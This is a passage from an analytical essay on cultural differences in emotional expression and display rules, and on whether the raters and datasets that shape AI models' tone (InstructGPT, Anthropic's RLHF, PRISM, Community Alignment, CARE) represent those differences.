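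Latin Americans were more expressive overall. They also expressed engaging emotions, such as closeness and guilt, more than disengaging ones, such as pride and anger, while European Americans did the opposite. But among pleasant emotions, both groups expressed closeness and friendliness more than pride, with a wider gap among Latin Americans. Among unpleasant emotions, both expressed anger and frustration more than guilt and shame, with a wider gap among European Americans.

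Expression also depended on the situation. Latin Americans expressed positive engaging emotions particularly when something bad had happened to someone else, and European Americans expressed pride particularly when something good had happened to themselves. When a user in Mexico has just missed out on a job, it may therefore be more fitting for an assistant to express closeness than calm or optimism.

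A second study repeated the comparison with Colombians and added people in Japan. The Japanese expressed positive emotions less than both other groups but expressed guilt and shame more. Two regions that researchers usually class as collectivist thus fall on opposite sides of the United States in how much positive feeling people express, which means collectivism alone can't predict restraint.

The results are open to interpretation. According to *Compassion in Mexico and the United States*, some researchers hold that Latin American societies are collectivist but foster independent selves who express themselves freely. On that view, independence would still go with expressiveness, though collectivism would still not go with restraint. In the University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023), Shinobu Kitayama, one of Salvador's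 co-researchers, suggests that the idea of expression as a sign of authentic individuality may itself be a cultural bias. Matsumoto and Hwang, discussing earlier work with similar items, doubt that "friendly feelings" are an emotion. That could matter for a theory of emotion, but it matters little for an assistant, whose replies can show friendliness either way. A more serious limitation is that people reported their own expression, not what others ought to show, and nobody observed their behavior.

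Japanese restraint also seems to be selective. *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* found that Japanese partners did not suppress their emotions during conflicts significantly more than Belgian partners overall, but the cultural difference was larger when disengaging emotions were prominent. Suppression was associated with poorer conflict resolution among the Belgians but not among the Japanese. Across a wider range of cultures, *Emotion regulation and mental health across cultures* (2025), a meta-analysis of 249 articles, found that habitual suppression was more harmful in those that are more indulgent and more driven by competition. An assistant that held back every feeling for Japanese users would apply a broader rule than Japanese couples seem to follow. An apology that admits fault might suit those users well, but a boast might not.

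### Where ideals and norms come apart

*Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* measured ideal affect, the feelings people want to have, in 54 Japanese and 54 Brazilian students. Japanese students wanted calm more than excitement (3.8 against 3.2), as expected. Brazilian students did not significantly prefer either (3.9 for calm, 3.7 for excitement), although earlier research had led the researchers to expect a preference for excitement. The sample is small, and most of the Brazilians came from well-off families. If the result holds, Latin American expressiveness may have more to do with warmth towards other people than with a taste for high arousal, and a developer who gave Brazilian users extra exclamation marks would be misreading it.

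In *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021) asked 244 students in Hong Kong and 253 in the Netherlands whether their society sees each emotion as appropriate, values it and approves of it. Hong Kong students rated excitement and euphoria as more appropriate than Dutch students did. Dutch students rated feeling peaceful as more valued and more approved of. This is roughly the reverse of what we would expect if Western societies favored excitement and East Asian societies favored calm.

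The societies differed in how appropriate students thought excitement was, but not reliably in how much students thought people valued it. However, the question was about the emotion, not specifically about showing it. The researchers had also adjusted the ratings for how each group used the scale, so a higher score means higher relative to that group's other answers.

### What people feel and what they show

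*Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?* (Yeung, Lun and colleagues, 2026) examines how often people say they feel and express emotions, rather than what they believe people should show. It analyses answers from 12,549 people, mostly students, in 48 nations and regions, to a survey conducted from 2016 to 2018. Respondents rated how often they felt each of 30 emotions and how often they expressed it, from 1 (never) to 9 (all the time), where 4 means a couple of times a week, 5 once a day, and 6 a couple of times a day. The gaps in the table below are expression minus experience, in Cohen's d, so a negative number means that people express an emotion less often than they feel it.

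| Place | Expression of positive emotions | Gap, positive emotions | Gap, negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 6.31 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| Brazil | 5.57 | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| Mexico | 5.26 | −0.35 | −0.67 |
| United States | 5.24 | −0.07 | −0.55 |
| Netherlands | 4.62 | −0.55 | −1.04 |
| Japan | 4.27 | −0.43 | −0.57 |
| Hong Kong | 4.26 | 0.04 | −0.51 |
| United Kingdom | 4.25 | −0.29 | −0.80 |

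Americans and Japanese held back negative emotions to almost the same degree, which is hard to reconcile with the lesson textbooks might draw from Friesen's film. They differed on positive emotions, which Americans expressed nearly as often as they felt them. British students reported expressing positive emotions about as rarely as Japanese students did, and a full point less than Americans. If assistants have an American register, it may suit neither British nor Japanese users well.

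Individualism did not predict either gap, but development predicted the gap for negative emotions. People held these emotions back more in countries with more trust, better institutions and a higher score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which alone accounted for 26% of the variation between countries. Yeung and colleagues suggest that where institutions work, people mistreated by an official can file a complaint and have less need to look angry. The finding is a correlation from an analysis that was not registered in advance, though the pattern held in a second dataset of 65 nations. People were recalling their own behaviour, and some national samples were small (139 in the United Kingdom).

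The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports on a series of studies in which people's emotions resembled those of their compatriots more closely in individualist countries than in collectivist ones. This was true of both the emotions people felt and those they wanted to feel. A national average may therefore be a worse guide to the individual user in collectivist countries, where developers might be most tempted to rely on one.

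These findings support premise 1 in that countries differ in which feelings people show and think they should show. But they give developers no simple rule for predicting the local norm, because categories like East and West, or individualist and collectivist, predict it poorly.

### Which rule applies to an assistant

Display rules depend on the relationship between the people involved, and an AI assistant has no settled social role. It might count as a friend, a servant who takes orders, an expert who knows more than the user, a shop worker or a stranger. Matsumoto's 1990 ratings give a rough idea of how much the role matters. The table matches each role with the nearest situation in that study and gives the ratings for showing happiness and sadness.

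| Role | Nearest situation | Happiness, US | Happiness, Japan | Sadness, US | Sadness, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | With close friends | 7.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Shop worker | With casual acquaintances | 7.3 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Stranger | In public | 7.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Expert | With people of lower status | 7.2 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Servant | With people of higher status | 7.4 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

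Americans and Japanese agree completely about showing happiness to friends, but differ by more than a point about showing it in public and by somewhat less about showing it to people of higher status. So whether a cheerful assistant offends a Japanese norm may depend on whether the user treats it as a friend or a stranger. For sadness, the role matters far more than the country. The American rating is about three points lower for a superior than for a close friend, while the American and Japanese ratings for a superior differ by only 0.2. These ratings apply only loosely to assistants, because the students were rating displays of their own sadness, while an assistant that says it is sorry about a lost job is displaying sadness on someone else's behalf.

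Employers add display rules of their own. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described flight attendants whose airline trained them to be warm and smile even at rude passengers. She used the term *emotional labour* for managing one's feelings to produce the display a job requires. The book also looked at bill collectors, whose job called for a stern and suspicious manner. Both groups worked in the United States, so national culture can't explain the difference.

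Developers make similar choices when they write guidelines. OpenAI's approved reply to a user who calls the assistant their favourite AI would suit a friend. Anthropic's remark about the high bar for expressing feelings at work fits a colleague or a consultant. Neither role suits everything people ask for. The same person might want help with a tax form in the afternoon and want to talk about a divorce at night, in the same language and from the same place.

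## Do these norms apply to other people and to machines?

Premise 2 is that cultural differences in emotional norms carry over to what people want from an assistant. For this to be true, people who value excitement in themselves must also like it in others, and must then like it in software. Psychologists have tested the first claim with experiments. The only evidence on the second comes from surveys, none of which measured reactions to an excited or calm assistant.

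### Judging other people's smiles

*Cultural Variation in Social Judgments of Smiles* (Tsai, Blevins and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies in which European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese judged people with excited smiles (mouth open, teeth showing) and calm smiles (mouth closed). Participants rated from 1 to 5 how extraverted and how friendly each person seemed, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much higher people with excited smiles scored than people with calm smiles.

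| What participants saw | Sample (European American, Hong Kong Chinese) | Gap, European Americans | Gap, Hong Kong Chinese | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated faces | 65, 68 | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Photographs of real faces | 83, 81 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Facebook profiles | 61, 95 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Videos of job applicants | 98, 100 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Both groups thought the excited people were friendlier and more outgoing, but the gap was about twice as large for European Americans. The first three studies mixed White and Asian faces, and the race of the face didn't affect this result. Excitement did not make people seem more competent, and with the computer-generated faces, both groups rated the calm smiles as more competent.

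Of the four studies, the job study is the closest to an assistant's register, because the applicants differed in their words and tone of voice as well as their smiles. Participants imagined hiring for an internship, watched three equally qualified young men introduce themselves, and chose one. The excited applicant used words such as "passionate", the calm one used words such as "relaxed", and the neutral one used no pleasant emotion words.

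| Applicant | Hired by European Americans | Hired by Hong Kong Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 47% | 29% |
| Calm | 38% | 44% |
| Neutral | 15% | 27% |

The groups differed most in how often they hired the excited applicant, but they also saw the neutral one differently. European Americans rated the neutral applicant 1.06 points less warm and agreeable than the excited one, compared with 0.37 points for Hong Kong Chinese (d = 0.75 for the difference between the groups). Tsai and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller in Hong Kong because participants there mostly saw the neutral applicant as calm. If people read text in the same way, a flat reply to "I passed my exam" could sound cold to an American but calm to someone in Hong Kong. However, each group watched actors from its own culture speaking its own language, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the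 actors.

People's own ideals explain only part of these judgements. In the studies with computer-generated faces and Facebook profiles, European Americans wanted to feel excitement more than Hong Kong Chinese did, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the difference in how friendly and outgoing they thought the excited people were. In the other two studies, the groups did not differ in how much they wanted excitement but still judged the smiles differently. Perhaps people also judge smiles by what they are used to seeing, or by what they think is proper. In earlier research that Tsai and colleagues review, Americans associated more smiling with being more trustworthy, while Japanese people associated it with being less trustworthy.

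Within the groups, people who wanted excitement more rated excited faces as friendlier and more outgoing in all four studies. But wanting excitement had no overall effect on whom participants hired, and wanting calm didn't predict how they rated calm smiles in any study. So the evidence that people like others who show the emotion they themselves want to feel is fairly good for excitement and weak for calm, at least when they judge strangers quickly.

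### Taking advice from an excited or calm physician

Most people use an assistant to get something done, which makes it more like an adviser than a face in a photograph. In *Patients Respond More Positively to Physicians Who Focus on Their Ideal Affect*, Sims and Tsai (2015) tested whether an adviser's emotional style affects how well people follow the advice. They recruited 101 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area, aged 27 to 87, to try out a "virtual health center". They randomly assigned each participant an online physician who expressed and promoted either excitement or calm. For five days the participants reported how closely they had followed the recommendations, and then they rated the physician.

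The more participants wanted to feel excited, the more they followed the excited physician's advice, and the same was true of calm and the calm physician. They also gave higher ratings to a physician whose manner matched how they wanted to feel. Neither their usual mood nor their mood that day systematically predicted either outcome. This time the pattern held for calm as well as excitement, perhaps partly because participants had days to respond to the physician, whereas they had judged the faces at a glance.

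Sims, Koopmann-Holm and colleagues (2017) compared cultural groups in *Asian Americans Respond Less Favorably to Excitement (vs. Calm)-Focused Physicians*. In their first study, 198 adults read profiles of two physicians with comparable training and said how likely they would be to choose each. The profiles had no photographs, so participants had only text to go on, as they would with a chatbot. European Americans leaned most towards the excited physician, Hong Kong Chinese leaned least, and Chinese Americans were in between.

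In the second study, 81 community college students watched a video of a physician giving recommendations and later tried to recall them. Asian Americans remembered less of what the excited physician had said than European Americans did. If this also happens with assistants, register could affect how much users remember of the same information, as well as how pleasant they find the reply. A third study found that Asian Americans rated an excited online physician less positively than European Americans did. Like the 2015 experiment, it had 101 participants, and they may be the same people, so it may not be independent evidence.

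A weakness of this research is that the physicians differed in what they promoted as well as how they sounded. In the written profiles, the excited physician promoted a dynamic lifestyle and the calm one a relaxed lifestyle, so someone who wanted a quiet life may have chosen the calm physician for the lifestyle rather than the tone. A study of assistants could separate the two by keeping the advice fixed and changing only the punctuation and wording, as in the three replies about the exam.

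### Should an assistant share the user's ideal or complement it?

The physician studies suggest that people respond well to someone who shares their ideal affect, the emotions they want to feel. An assistant that matched a user's ideal affect rather than their current mood would reply calmly to someone who is panicking about a deadline and wants to be calm.

But people sometimes want others to have qualities they do not want for themselves. Sims and Tsai mention an experiment in which patients who liked doctors to take charge were more satisfied with a dominant virtual physician than other patients were. The first group wanted a doctor who complemented them. Similarly, a person who loves excitement might want a calm assistant when filling in a tax form.

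In the experiments on influence and adjustment, students who gave instructions wanted more excitement than students who followed them. Users mostly give instructions and assistants mostly follow them, so if people expect the same difference in feeling from software, they may want an assistant to be calmer than they want to be themselves. Nobody has tested that inference, and on average the physician studies found matching. But sharing a patient's hopes for a healthy life is part of a physician's job, and it isn't obvious that the same is true of a program fixing a spreadsheet.

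A developer could ask users how they want to feel and, separately, how they want the assistant to sound, for several different tasks. If the answers were only weakly correlated, research on ideal affect would be a poor guide to the assistant's register, even if it describes people well.

### Control and connection

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, start from a different theory, which distinguishes two models of the self. In the *independent* model, a person is separate from the surroundings and acts on them, while in the *interdependent* model, a person is connected to the surroundings and adjusts to them. AI is part of the surroundings, so the researchers expect people with an independent model to want to control it and people with an interdependent model to want to connect with it.

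In a pilot survey that tested the starting assumption without mentioning AI, 373 people saw seven pictures of a person and an environment joined by arrows of different sizes, and chose the one they considered ideal. On a scale where 7 meant that the person strongly influences the environment, European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese respondents 3.62.

In the main survey, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese respondents each read about one possible future AI, such as a system that manages a home, helps people learn or finds errors on an assembly line. They rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel connected to it. They also chose one description of an ideal AI from each of nine pairs. The table gives the percentage who chose the description shown.

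| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| AI has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI maintains a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| AI also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| AI behaves differently across situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

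These are large differences. The means and standard deviations give a Cohen's d between Chinese and European Americans of about 0.5 for control and 1.15 for connection, compared with 0.32 for wanting to feel excitement. On the same assumptions as before, 79% of the time a random Chinese respondent would rate connection higher than a random European American would.

Some of this may come from how people use rating scales. The Chinese respondents rated control and connection almost equally (3.72 and 3.81), which would also happen if many of them rated everything fairly highly. The choices between descriptions, which are less open to this problem, show the same pattern. The Chinese sample was also younger and more male than the European American one, and a third of it failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans. The differences in the two groups' answers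 remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and when they included the respondents who had failed the checks.

The last row of the table shows that nearly nine in ten Chinese respondents wanted an AI that changes its behaviour with the situation, while two thirds of European Americans wanted one that stays the same. An assistant that uses the same register in every situation might therefore bother Chinese users even if that register fit Chinese norms.

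Other research also suggests that East Asians are more open to machines as social partners. Ge and colleagues cite a study in which Koreans and Japanese took a less human-centred view of a humanoid robot's mind than Germans and Americans did. People who hold such a view need not liken the machine to a human, since they may have other ideas of what an active, intelligent thing could be. In that case, making an assistant sound human would not be the obvious way to give them the connection they want.

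### Why connection is not the same as excitement

These results do not show that people in China want a more expressive assistant. Ge and colleagues asked whether an AI should have feelings, need care or take part in social life, not how it should sound, and their examples did not include chatbots. *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024), in which Stanford's AI institute, HAI, summarizes the study, notes that the researchers did not examine whether people's stated preferences match how they use AI.

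Connection does not require high arousal. The study opens with the Japanese film *Sayonara*, in which a robot reads poems to an abandoned, dying woman. The two share a close bond with hardly any excitement, and an American reviewer found the film "dreary". In text, the reply "You were so worried about this last week. I'm glad it's behind you" has lower arousal than "You PASSED!!! Amazing!!!" but conveys more connection. It refers to something the user said earlier and shows concern for how the user felt, while the more excited reply could have gone to anyone.

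The studies of ideal affect and of AI suggest that Chinese users would, on average, like a little less excitement and a good deal more closeness than European Americans would. A developer who knew only about the difference in excitement might make the Chinese version of an assistant cooler and more formal, and so less like what those users want. A developer could make the reverse mistake in the United States by presenting a lively assistant as a companion, when it could be lively without that role. The people who chose an AI with feelings might well still apply display rules about which feelings it should show, as they would to a colleague.

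### What people ask for in their own words

The studies described so far gave people fixed options. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries. The answers come from PRISM, a dataset that also records the same people's conversations with several models. Respondents were asked to imagine instructing an AI how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences the traits it should have and the behaviour they did not want.

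Human-like behaviour came up in 15% of the answers. Of the people who mentioned it, 57% asked for it (9% of the whole sample), 33% rejected it (5% of the whole sample) and 10% had mixed feelings. Far more people asked for truthfulness (49%), while 22% asked for politeness and 23% for kindness and friendliness. Fewer people mentioned an AI that tries to build a relationship with the user, with 43 for it and 15 against.

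People on the same side wanted different things. Many who favoured human-like behaviour just wanted a friendly tone that did not sound robotic, but some wanted emotional support, and one wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way". Among those against it, some wanted the AI to keep its distance and others worried that it might replace human relationships. A few said it should depend on the user, for example that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

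The study did not count requests for high or low arousal, so it can't show how many people want an excited assistant. The most common words in the friendliness category were "friendly" and "kind", which describe warmth and would fit a calm reply as well as an excited one. The study also can't show what the other 85% think about human-like behaviour, because respondents gave short answers about whatever came to mind first, and people may not ask for something they already get.

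Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also compared cultural regions in an exploratory analysis that accounted for age, gender, education and other characteristics. The table covers only people who mentioned human-like behaviour. For each region, it gives the difference from English-speaking countries in how likely these people were to favour that behaviour, as a 95% confidence interval in percentage points. Mixed answers count as unfavourable.

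| Region | Difference from English-speaking countries |
|---|---|
| Germanic Europe | 24 to 100 points less likely |
| Latin America | 90 points less likely to 2 more likely |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 70 less to 9 more |
| Nordic countries | 75 less to 16 more |
| Middle East | 57 less to 31 more |
| Mediterranean Europe | 50 less to 32 more |
| Asia (country unspecified) | 93 less to 52 more |
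| Sub-Saharan Africa | 28 less to 30 more |

Only Germanic Europe differed reliably. The difference was smaller, at 43 points, but still held when the researchers left out mixed answers and compared the region with all the others. Yet Germans do not seem to want less feeling from other people. In Koopmann-Holm's research, they were more likely than Americans to choose sympathy cards that dwelt on sadness. If both findings are right, a person can welcome open sorrow from an acquaintance and still not want a machine to act like an acquaintance. Such a gap between what people want from each other and what they want from machines would undermine premise 2.

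The other intervals are too wide to rule out much. Latin Americans did not stand out in asking for friendliness, although research on expressiveness suggests they would ask for more warmth, and if anything they were less keen on human-like behaviour. Respondents from Asia were 23 points less likely than others to ask for friendliness. This fits poorly with the Chinese wish for connection, but the interval runs from 2 to 44 points and the figure concerns one unidentified country. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that Africa was represented by one country and South America by two. All the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, whose expectations of software may be more alike across countries than those of their compatriots. The two human coders agreed only moderately about how to classify the answers.

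### Differences within countries

Even where cultures clearly differ, most of the variation is between individuals. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, cultural group accounted for 17% of the variation in how much people valued connection with AI, and 5% for control. It accounted for 33% when the researchers combined the nine choices into one score for how active and independent an AI should be. Culture therefore seems to be a better predictor of what people think an AI should be like than of how close they want to be to it.

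The African American results also show that country and language are crude categories. African Americans rated connection half a point higher than European Americans did, although both groups live in the United States and answered in English. A developer that set the register by country would treat the two groups the same.

In the open answers, gender and education mattered as well as region. Men were 12 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for friendliness, and people with graduate degrees were 9 points less likely than people with less education. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also cite research in which being male, young and highly educated strongly predicted positive attitudes to AI, while national culture mattered less.

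The hiring experiment gives a rough idea of how many people each default would suit. Suppose the applicants were three registers of an assistant and each participant chose the one they wanted. An excited default for everyone would suit 38% of participants, and a calm one would suit 41%. Giving each culture its favourite, excited for European Americans and calm for Hong Kong Chinese, would suit 45%. Hiring an intern is not the same as choosing an assistant, but on these figures a default tailored to each culture would do only slightly better than a calm one for everyone, and would still be wrong for more than half of each group.

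## Whose judgements shape the training

Premise 3 is that the people and documents that shape training represent some cultures more than others. Companies publish little about who rates replies for their current assistants, so the most detailed evidence is several years old. The rater pools in that evidence were small and unrepresentative, though less American than you might expect.

### The first rater pools

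OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI to help train InstructGPT, the forerunner to ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey: 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries, including Brazil, India and Zimbabwe, had one person each. None gave a nationality from East Asia or Western Europe. More than half the contractors didn't answer, so the real proportions may have been different. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the raters were more likely to be White and American, though 30% of those surveyed were Filipino.

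Anthropic drew on a different group, mostly US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They supplied about 80% of the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), and the team hired other workers on Upwork. In a survey of 115 general workers, 94 described themselves as White and three as Asian. The team also tried Mechanical Turk's international workers and found their data considerably worse, but based this on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. If these checks assessed writing quality, as the team's other checks did, they would have put people writing in a second language at a disadvantage.

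Most of the world is missing from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rater pools, which supports premise 3. But the idea that American raters reward American enthusiasm fits Anthropic's early data better than OpenAI's. Both groups worked almost entirely in English, so even the Bangladeshi contractors were judging how an assistant should sound in English.

To test whether it matters who the raters are, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors who produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT's replies about as strongly as the first group did. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Replacing some contractors with others therefore seems to change little. However, all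 of them came from the same two suppliers, so these tests can't show what would happen if, say, Japanese office workers replaced them.

A more recent study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), had a larger pool of 550 raters. Ten raters read each description of a situation and chose the better of two actions. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions that expressed the traits under study about equally often. The make-up of the pool could still matter for tone, because groups that make similar choices on average can disagree about particular situations, and choosing what to do is different from choosing how excited a reply should sound.

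### Screening, instructions and the job itself

The norms recorded in the data depend on more than the raters' nationality. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's contractors partly by how often their rankings of replies matched those of its own researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. A Filipino applicant whose taste was quite different from the researchers' was therefore less likely to be hired.

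The contractors worked from written instructions. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to settle borderline cases by asking which reply they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you". They also ticked a box if a reply was inappropriate for a customer assistant. This is a display rule for a particular job, much like the one Hochschild's flight attendants followed. A contractor could apply it and still speak differently to friends. The instructions did ask for sensitivity to international users, but the examples were about facts, such as not assuming that "football" means the American game.

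Instructions to raters can affect a model's tone in ways nobody intended. InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, giving several possible answers to a question with one fairly obvious answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what a model knows. They did not test this by changing the instruction, but if they are right, it made the model sound more tentative to everyone who used it.

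Anthropic mostly let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and they agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. It did send the workers it had selected some suggestions, including that they encourage the model to admit that it is an AI and that the model shouldn't simply play along when someone treats it as a real-life friend. Neither suggestion is about tone, but both affect which role the assistant plays, and display rules depend heavily on the role.

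Ouyang and colleagues point out that the preferences they collected depended on the instructions raters received, on the fact that rating was a paid job, and on who was paying. Raters who hope for more work have a reason to guess what the client likes. OpenAI's researchers made guessing easier by answering questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The company also influenced which messages the raters saw, because many came from early customers it had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

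Some raters may have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form an opinion only when asked, using whatever cues are at hand. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. People may well have firmer views about harm than about how excited a chatbot should be. A rater who has never thought about the latter could easily pick the first reply on the screen, or the longer one, and the reward model would be trained on that choice as if it were considered.

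### Raters under strain

The same person's judgements may also change over time. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters who spend weeks on distressing material may come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately and leave practical advice for later. Training on their choices could then make an assistant more consoling, whatever culture the raters come from.

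Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show why a large pool would not remove such a bias. Suppose unstrained raters choose the more comforting of two replies with probability p, that a share f of the ratings comes from people under strain, and that strain raises the probability by δ. The probability in the combined data is then

p + f × δ.

If 80% of raters choose the comforting reply half the time and the other 20% choose it 65% of the time, it wins 53% of the time overall. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions gives a more precise estimate of that 53% but doesn't bring it back to 50%. The same arithmetic applies to any leaning that some of the raters share, including a cultural one.

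Raters who share a workplace also provide less independent information than their number suggests. For groups of n raters whose judgements have a correlation of ρ within the group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ.

If 1,000 raters fall into groups of 200 and the correlation between ratings within each group is 0.1, the pool is equivalent to 1,000 divided by 20.9, or about 48 independent raters. These values are only illustrations, and nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate assistants.

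This hypothesis has not yet been tested. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who screen violent and abusive posts, and there is little about people who compare chatbot replies. The proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how soon and how strongly each reply validates the user's feelings. If strain matters in the way Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict, the extra comfort should appear mostly in replies to people in distress. Equal warmth in replies to neutral prompts would fit the hypothesis less well. Even a positive result wouldn't identify the cause, because a company might have designed its assistant to be consoling.

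To find the cause, researchers would need to know who the raters were, what they had been reading and how their choices changed over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that this information is proprietary. The public therefore can't check how many people rate replies for today's ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, where they live, which languages they work in or what they are told about tone. Premise 3 is therefore largely untested for the models people use now, though it is well supported for those of 2022.

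### Three attempts to widen the pool

Researchers have built public datasets with broader groups of raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The previous section described these participants' written wishes for AI. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected the Community Alignment dataset for Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) covers Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture.

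| Dataset | Raters | Countries or cultures | Languages | What raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | English | How good a reply is, from "Terrible" to "Perfect" |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Which of four replies they prefer |
| CARE | 9, plus 9 to check agreement | Chinese, Arab, Japanese | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese | How culturally appropriate a reply is, from 1 to 10 |

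None of the three measured emotional tone, and each would need a different change to do so.

PRISM comes closest to recording people's own taste, because Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines about what makes a reply good. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, on topics they chose, and rated the replies on a slider. They then rated the model they liked best on qualities such as factuality, creativity, safety and writing quality, but not on warmth or excitement. Their free-text comments include remarks on style, which someone could search for complaints about tone. The researchers also told the models to keep replies to 50 words, so a reply could include an emoji but not much consolation.

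PRISM is less global than its 75 countries make it sound. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, the British and American groups had 300 people each, together 40% of the total. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the whole sample leans White, Western and educated. They also found that the qualities people had called important beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a reply. If tone works the same way, asking people what tone they want could give a different answer from watching which replies they choose.

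Community Alignment has more languages and more data, with 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. Its replies varied in the values they reflected. For a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," the religious reply is a wish that the user's faith will bring strength, and the secular one is a reminder that healing takes time. Both are gentle and low in arousal, so a preference between them shows something about the rater's views on religion but not about the emotional register they prefer. One of the value dimensions is misleadingly named "self-expression". It contrasts individual autonomy with economic and physical security, and someone could value autonomy highly while keeping every feeling private.

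Zhang and colleagues' most useful finding for register is that raters get to choose from a narrow range of replies. They surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and compared their choices with what 21 models wrote for the same prompts. The models' English replies clustered around secular and self-expression values and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one that reflected traditional values. Asking for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

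Something similar could easily happen with tone. If every available reply to "I passed my exam" is cheerful, a rater in Osaka who wants a calm one can only choose the least cheerful. Hiring more Japanese raters would not help much unless they had calmer replies to choose from. Nobody seems to have measured how much the replies shown to raters differ in arousal, although this would be easy to do with existing datasets.

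CARE deals with culture most directly. Its 3,490 questions cover food, proverbs, etiquette and everyday habits, and native speakers rated replies from nine models. International students wrote some of the questions after searching social media for posts about culture shock. Training on these ratings modestly improved several smaller models. For example, the score of Google's Gemma 2 9B on questions about Arab culture rose from 5.33 to 5.84 out of 10.

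Only two people supplied the main ratings for the whole Arab world, and five for Japan, although they agreed closely with the people who checked their work. The research on ideal affect found large differences between people within a country, so two raters could not represent the range of tones that Arabic speakers want, even if they agreed perfectly about wedding customs. Each rating also covers the whole reply, so a low score doesn't show whether the facts were wrong, the advice was rude or the tone was too familiar.

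### Users and AI judges

Companies also learn from ordinary users, who are more numerous and more varied than any pool of contractors. Their feedback comes from sources such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and public voting sites. On one such site, LMArena, visitors type a message, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place. Its replies were long, chatty and full of emoji, and LMArena found in an early analysis that style and tone had influenced the votes. This suggests that visitors reward expressive replies, though they may have liked the length or the friendliness more than the excitement.

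The people who vote and click are not a random sample of users, let alone of humanity. A user who finds an assistant's enthusiasm tiresome may close the window without leaving feedback, and norms about criticizing openly could affect who presses thumbs-down. Outsiders can't tell whether these clicks balance the contractors' judgements, because companies don't publish enough about where the clicks come from or how much weight they carry.

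Other feedback comes from AI models that compare replies in place of people. The developers of Tulu 3, an openly documented family of models, used OpenAI's GPT-4o both to write some of the example replies and to compare new ones. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, a judge that favours its own manner can pass it to a model that the judge's original raters never assessed. Tulu 3 could have inherited some of the taste of OpenAI's raters this way, and models trained on Tulu 3's output could inherit it in turn. Using an AI judge therefore makes it much harder to trace whose norms a model has learned.

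### What the companies' documents ask for

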